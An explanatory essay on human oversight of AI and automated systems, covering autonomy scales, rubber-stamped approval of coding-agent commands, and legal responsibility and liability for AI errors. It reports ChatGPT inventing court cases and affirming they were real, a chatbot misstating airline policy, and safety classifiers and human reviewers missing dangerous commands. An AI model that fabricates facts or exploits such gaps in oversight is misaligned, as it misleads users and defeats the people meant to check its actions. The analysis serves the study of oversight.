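Engineers have usually measured control by how much the machine does. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does all the deciding. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, then suggests one, then selects one, and the person can ignore it. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person time to veto the choice before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8, it reports only if asked, and at level 9, only if it decides the person should know. At level 10, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

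An inline code suggestion is at about level 3. An agent that asks permission for every command is at level 5, and one that works freely and lists its actions afterwards is at level 7.

Recent scales for AI agents have a similar form. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses five levels, from a user who directs the work to one who only observes, and places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user at every step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. If the approver never reads the requests, a system at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale operates more like level 7.

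All these scales suggest that a person gives up control as the machine does more. Shneiderman disputes this in *Human-Centered AI*, the book in which he rejected the word "teammate". He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and argues that good design can provide a lot of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer frames the shot, sees a preview and decides when to press the button. It automates far more than an old film camera, yet gives most people more control over their pictures.

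One objection is that this holds only where people can check the outcome easily. A photographer sees at once that a picture is bad and can easily take another. A programmer may need most of an hour to check an agent's 400-line change, and a wrong voucher rule looks much like a right one. Checking everything takes up much of the time that the automation saved, but if she checks less, she gives up control for speed, as the older scale implies.

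Shneiderman can reply that designers can make checking easier, and he recommends previews and records of what a system has done. An agent might show a dozen sample baskets with the delivery charge before and after its change. The programmer would then notice within seconds that a £55 basket with a £10 voucher had lost its free delivery. But these tools help only with effects that somebody thought to display, and no preview can show whether colleagues will find the code easy to change in three years. Automation and control can therefore coexist in some tasks, but in others this is only a goal.

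### Watching a machine that is usually right

When a machine does most of the work, people are often left to monitor it. Bainbridge's paper, which supplied several of Sellen and Horvitz's warnings about co-pilots, explains why this is hard. A designer who considers people unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. They then have to supervise a system that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. If it also decides faster and takes more into account, they can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how they would know whether the results really are acceptable.

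The obvious remedies have their own problems. Making operators keep a log may not make them pay attention, because, as Bainbridge observes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. The best systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields three decades later, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

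Code is easier to supervise than a chemical plant in one respect, because reviewers can take their time over a pull request. But agents also ask for permission while they work, and answering those requests is much more like watching a control panel on which almost nothing happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

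Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

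An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most permission requests, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published counts can be broken down further:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, but the testers would have added almost nothing as a second line of defence. Including them would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

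Three things weaken the comparison somewhat. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Blocking every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so the classifier's rate of false alarms matters too. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and professionals who caught twice as many would miss nearly three-quarters of them.

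The experiment also doesn't isolate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence or one's own judgement. The testers may not have read the request, and nobody tested whether they would have read it more carefully if a colleague had sent it. The mammogram readers who missed more cancers after a false all-clear are a clearer example because they were looking at the images. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave their AI system too little weight, so people don't always defer to machines, but they seem especially likely to do so after approving a long run of similar requests.

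### One hour of review

Even an attentive reviewer runs out of time. Suppose she has an hour a day, and needs one minute to learn what each change is for and eleven more to check it properly. If she spends less time checking, her chance of catching a fault falls in proportion. One change in ten is faulty, and she merges every change unless she finds a fault.

| Changes | Minutes for each | Chance of catching a fault | Faulty changes, on average | Faults merged, on average |
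|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 45% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 5% | 4 | 3.8 |

The reviewer's authority is the same in every row. With forty changes, she catches fewer faults than with five, although there are eight times as many to find, because she spends forty of her sixty minutes learning what the changes are for. Real reviewers may do better, since some faults are obvious at a glance. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect matters because agents have already doubled the load per reviewer at the company He and colleagues studied.

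She could do better by picking five of the forty at random, checking them fully and merging the rest unread. She would then let through 3.5 faults on average instead of 3.8, and gradually learn how often the agents go wrong. If she can pick the five riskiest and these contain half the faults, she merges only two faults. But if she judges risk so poorly that the five contain no faults, she merges all four.

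### Supervising by exception

Experienced users of coding agents seem to have moved towards the selective approach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code up to early 2026, when the product asked for approval of each action unless users changed the setting. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share was above 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent at first. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

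Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The argument that this is a reasonable form of control runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so a person who must approve each one soon stops reading the requests.
2. People do use their judgement on larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent put to them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests.
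3. Most mistakes can be undone. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's sample of business use appeared irreversible.
4. So a person who approves the plan, can follow and stop the work, and confirms only the dangerous steps has more control than one who approves everything.

The first two steps are convincing, though a user who rejects a plan may just want a different one. The third is less reassuring than it looks, because at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon takes four that nobody can undo. The estimate also comes from Claude's own reading of the records.

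The evidence on interruptions is weaker. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they have more time to interrupt each turn, so the rate could rise even if they watch no more closely than beginners. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. According to The Decoder's summary, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally.

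*SWE-chat*, an outside study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5 per cent of turns, which fits Anthropic's figures, but in a further 45.7 per cent they waited until it had finished and then corrected it, reported a failure or rejected the work. These users were clearly not approving everything without checking, though they are early adopters and may not be typical.

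The same data cast doubt on whether the agent will alert users to problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two teams may have counted different things as a question. Baumann and colleagues also report that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and that users usually found errors only by looking for them.

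Users can also push back often and still miss problems they aren't looking for, such as security holes, which aren't visible on the screen the way a missing feature is. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, people objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in that code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Some of this difference may reflect the kinds of project in which people let an agent write everything.

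The fourth step therefore holds only if something reliably picks out the exceptions. In Claude Code, the classifier increasingly does this. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so how people supervise the agent now depends partly on the company's choice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The agent's work is also getting harder to follow. *Trustworthy agents*, published by Anthropic, acknowledges that when an agent hands parts of a task to several subagents, the user no longer sees a single thread of actions.

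An organisation can test whether its supervisors are actually overseeing the work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. It also suggests slipping in proposals with important errors, blocked from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. Where people are supposed to take over in an emergency, it recommends timing how long they need to regain competent control.

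### Rules that require a person

Lawmakers have often assumed that human supervision works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on algorithms in the public sector. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Others insist that officials keep their discretion, or that their review be "meaningful", as Washington State requires for some uses of facial recognition. Green's argument against relying on such rules is roughly this:

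1. The rules let governments use an algorithm for serious decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the rules expect of them.
3. So the condition doesn't protect the public from a faulty algorithm.
4. It does make the algorithm look safe, which helps agencies to adopt it without fixing it.
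5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can point to the official who had the final say.

On this argument, a rule that requires oversight can be worse than no protection, because it makes a system seem legitimate when nobody can actually oversee it. Like the caseworker who must justify every departure, the official in the fifth step has little beyond formal authority.

The second step is true as a warning, but it is too sweeping if it means that people never help. In the colitis study, for example, doctors and an AI system together did better than either alone. The fourth step is plausible, but a survey of policies can show only that lawmakers rely on oversight, not that an agency would have rejected its algorithm without a rule requiring oversight.

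Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. The reviewers, like caseworkers, could be hurried or badly informed, but they would examine the system once, with time to call for tests, whereas a caseworker has to judge one output after another.

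The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote, partly addresses this. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The Act counts many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not qualify.

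These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 covers information, competence and the power to stop or undo fairly well. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time and protection from a manager who tracks how often they object, but neither article limits how many cases one person may have to check in an hour. Awareness of automation bias also does little to help if people stop reading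 because they have already approved fifty similar requests.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps, but how much depends on how well each one checks. If each caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, together they would catch about a quarter, even if their mistakes were unrelated.

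## Who is responsible for joint work

Even with two reviewers, some mistakes will reach the public, as the online shop's wrong voucher rule did. Responsibility for overcharging the customers can mean several things, and different people may be responsible in each sense.

### Blame, liability, answerability and credit

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. If a pharmacist hands over the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle, she doesn't meet the knowledge condition unless she should have noticed the error.

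To *blame* someone is to hold a bad result against them, which is fair only if they meet both conditions. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for a loss, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. *Answerability* is the duty to explain what happened and why. *Credit* is blame's counterpart for good results. In the shop's case, the programmer should be able to explain why she merged the change, and the company owes its customers refunds, but perhaps nobody deserves much blame.

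### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. With ordinary machines, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If a candle burns a house down while its owner is using it normally, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, for example if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

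Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself and learns from camera images which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer that his method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
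2. Some machines keep changing the rules they act on while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict particular actions.
3. Supervision can't restore control if the machine is too fast or has more information than the supervisor, or if no expert is available.
4. So for some of these machines' actions, there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
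6. So society faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Matthias illustrates the third premise with a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system.

The second premise doesn't quite fit most current language models, whose internal settings usually stay the same between requests. But their developers can't predict particular outputs either. Matthias had already pointed out that nobody can look inside a neural network and see what it has learned, so the argument doesn't depend on machines that learn in use.

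The first premise is more doubtful. Someone who lets a dog that bites run loose in a park is responsible when it bites a child, even though he couldn't have predicted which child or when. Matthias considers a similar point about lifts that learn. He argues that knowing 97 per cent of them work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors, so such figures don't help assign responsibility. But they do help settle whether it was reasonable to install the lifts. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate matter.

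Whether there is a gap therefore depends largely on whether responsibility for taking a risk extends to the harm that follows. It plausibly does if the risk was reckless. If a company tested its system well and warned its customers but still caused harm, blaming anyone seems unfair, as it was with the Mars technician. That leaves a gap in blame, but a smaller one than Matthias describes. He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, although the law can make a company pay even when nobody is to blame.

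### Who could fill the gap

The obvious candidate for responsibility is whoever put the system to work. The shop decided to let an agent change its code, benefits from the speed, and could have kept the agent out of the pricing files. These are good reasons to make the shop explain the error and pay for it. Whether anyone there is also to blame depends on what they knew about agents when they made the decision.

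Another proposal is that somebody should accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The shop's head of engineering could make a similar promise about its agents. Customers would then know whom to ask for an explanation, and the head of engineering would have a reason to insist on better tests. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, any more than a false confession does. The promise also means little if the person making it can't refuse to use the system.

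The philosopher Sven Nyholm offers a more ambitious reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), which discusses self-driving cars and military robots. In outline:

1. A self-driving car does act in a limited sense, because it pursues a goal and adjusts to its surroundings.
2. It doesn't act independently, because people set its goal, supervise it, and can stop or change it.
3. So its actions are part of a joint activity that people lead.
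4. When one party leads a joint activity and the other can't be held responsible, responsibility falls on the leader.
5. So responsibility stays with people, and the difficulty is to work out which people.

The mountain rescuer and her dog fit this account well, as does a programmer who steers an AI system through a long chat. The second and fourth steps are harder to defend when the task is delegated. The programmer led the work in the sense that she started it, but she had no part in choosing the voucher rule. Nyholm can answer that others also lead, including the company that trains and updates the model, but each of them may lead only a little. The supplier didn't know the shop's delivery policy, the managers never settled it, and the programmer didn't know that the agent had touched it. Nyholm's argument shows that some of these people should have to answer for the result, but not that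 any of them had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame one person too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

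On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

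Vasquez had been looking at a phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

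The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had real control at that moment and wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her, alone, the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had described decades earlier as one people do badly. The company had much more control than she did over the likelihood and consequences of a lapse. The objection is that the criminal law punished only Vasquez.

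A software company could do the same to a reviewer who has one hour for forty pull requests. If she misses a serious fault, the log will show that she approved it, but not that her manager had made proper review impossible.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Responsibility is much easier to assign when lawyers use AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz did research with ChatGPT, which generated several fake court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, it answered yes. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the court questioned whether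 they existed, which counted heavily against them.

There is no responsibility gap here. Neither lawyer could have predicted what ChatGPT would write, but either could have looked up the cases in minutes. By signing, LoDuca also accepted responsibility in advance, which was fair because he was free to withhold his signature until he had checked the cases.

American courts have differed on whom to sanction when several people contributed to a mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline that contained false citations and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief without checking them. In May 2025, a special master ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but chose not to penalise individual lawyers. *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided two months later, involved a lawyer who had added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft. Judge Anna Manasco reasoned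 that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring anyone, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. She did not sanction their firm.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases from around the world. Many involve people who represented themselves. These people have the same duty as lawyers not to mislead the court, but they are less likely to know that chatbots can invent cases or how to check a citation, so they may deserve less blame for the same mistake.

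### Answering for AI-written code

A pull request is harder to check than a citation, and reviewers often don't know whether the submitter understands the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners with code review experience how they decide which AI-written changes deserve their time. The table shows how many would be likely to accept a change without further explanation once it passed automated tests.

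| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganisation meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The real effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and was specifically about further *human* explanation.

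Reviewers mostly wanted a person to be responsible for the code. About 42 per cent required evidence that a known human would maintain it, while only 19 per cent said they applied the same entry criteria whoever wrote a change. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay to maintain it, 56 per cent would ask the newcomer to show they understood it before starting a review. Only 13 per cent would close a submission because it looked like unmodified AI output.

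They justified this extra scrutiny by pointing to the work that careless contributors pass on to others. One reviewer complained of serving as "a human debugger" for someone else's bot. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change looks complete but nobody has explained its purpose, checked it or agreed to maintain it. Most respondents who discussed the difference in effort didn't object to AI itself, and were willing to help a contributor who had understood and tested the change.

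Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required disclosure.

A reviewer can learn from disclosure that AI was involved, but not whether anyone checked the result. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend a "stewardship trace", a record of what AI generated, what a person revised, which checks someone ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. If the shop had required one, the programmer would have had to list the files she had checked, and might have discovered the change to the voucher rule. The record would also help protect her from unfair blame by showing what she had and hadn't been able to examine.

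A contributor can have a model write this record too, so reviewers may be wise to put more weight on how people behave during the review. About 82 per cent rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential in judging a newcomer, compared with 23 per cent for an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change. It is easier for someone who pastes each question into a chatbot and returns the answer, so a short live conversation would be a better test for risky changes.

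### Less credit but full blame

A programmer who takes responsibility for AI-written code may find that the arrangement is lopsided. If the code fails, it is her fault, and if it works, people say that the AI wrote it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp, Nyholm and colleagues argued in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that this pattern can be justified. Their reasoning is roughly this:

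1. A person earns credit for a good result through the skill, effort or judgement they put into it.
2. Generative AI lets people get good results with much less of these.
3. A person earns blame for a bad result by being careless or intending harm, which takes no skill or effort.
4. So using AI can reduce the credit a person deserves without reducing the blame.

A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without reading it deserves little praise for its arguments, even if they are excellent. If the brief cites invented cases, she deserves blame because she didn't read it.

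Earp and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge this way in *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. The participants judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a personalised model trained on their own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who had used either model more than those who had worked without AI.

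The results suggest that credit depends on how much of the user's own past work went into the model, while blame mostly doesn't. Participants judged short descriptions of strangers, so the results don't show how a manager treats an employee she knows. However, reviewers' comments are consistent with the results. In 57 per cent of usable answers about differences in effort, respondents described giving more help and explanation to contributors who had visibly put in more work themselves.

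The second step of the argument doesn't hold for all joint work. If a programmer notices that the voucher rule is undecided, asks the managers and then has an agent write the code, she has supplied the most important judgement and deserves credit for it. "Full blame" can also be too harsh, as in the case of the overloaded reviewer, because people should be blamed less when they have less control.

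The asymmetry also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Someone who discloses it may lose credit for good work and gains no protection if the work is bad. A project that requires disclosure could reduce this temptation by publicly crediting careful checking and not holding disclosure against contributors.

### How the law divides liability

An injured customer usually wants compensation more than a theory of blame. Several parties may owe it on different grounds. In simplified form, and leaving aside differences between countries:

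| Party | Usual ground for liability | In the voucher case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Carelessness or breach of a professional duty | The programmer, though customers would rarely sue her |
| Employer | Carelessness by employees in the course of their work | The shop |
| Deployer | Its contracts and what it tells customers | The shop, which promised free delivery |
| Developer | A defective product, or its contract with the deployer | The agent's supplier, if its contract with the shop allows a claim |

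The best-known ruling on a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, although another page of the site said the opposite. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, which it said treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

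The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada chose the chatbot and controlled the website, and a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. Moffatt's claim didn't depend on who within the company or its suppliers caused the mistake.

#### The EU's new rules on defective products

Liability for developers is changing more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that the directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, including as an online service, and treats providers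 of AI systems as manufacturers.

Two provisions bear on Matthias's argument. A manufacturer may be liable for a defect that arises because an AI system keeps learning, as long as the system remains under the manufacturer's control. And if technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or effect unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The law can therefore require a company to pay for behaviour it didn't predict, without deciding whether the company deserves blame. A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though according to Eversheds Sutherland, member states may remove or restrict this defence.

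The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use only for work. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives bad career advice from a language model as an example of what falls outside product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money that the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with its clients. The shop's overcharged customers lost only money, so they couldn't use the directive and would have to rely on the shop's promise of free delivery.

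The retired nurse could be more exposed. Suppose she starts selling her choir app in the EU, and a faulty update destroys a customer's family photos. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but not an app that someone sells. Januschewsky (2026), who builds software with Claude Code, warns other small businesses in Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung* that anyone who offers an app commercially will be liable without fault. The nurse could owe compensation for a defect in code she can't read. This is hard on her, but otherwise the customer would bear the loss, and the nurse chose to sell the app and could have paid someone to test it.

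#### An uneven start

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as having finished. Another 12 countries were under way, and 13, including France and Spain, reported no significant progress. That count appears to omit Germany's new act, which was published on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The German act allows courts to order evidence from third parties, such as software suppliers, as well as from the company being sued. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

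These delays matter because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until national law does. In a country that is late, a claimant would have to use the existing law, though the courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Britain is outside the EU and still consulting. According to Legal 500, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October that software and AI systems count as products there too, and expects to report in late 2027.

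In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new legislation, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. But the Act doesn't give people a general right to compensation. Someone who loses a job offer because of a faulty hiring system has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so the new product rules don't help her. She has to rely on national law, such as the rules against discrimination, and may struggle to prove what the system did.
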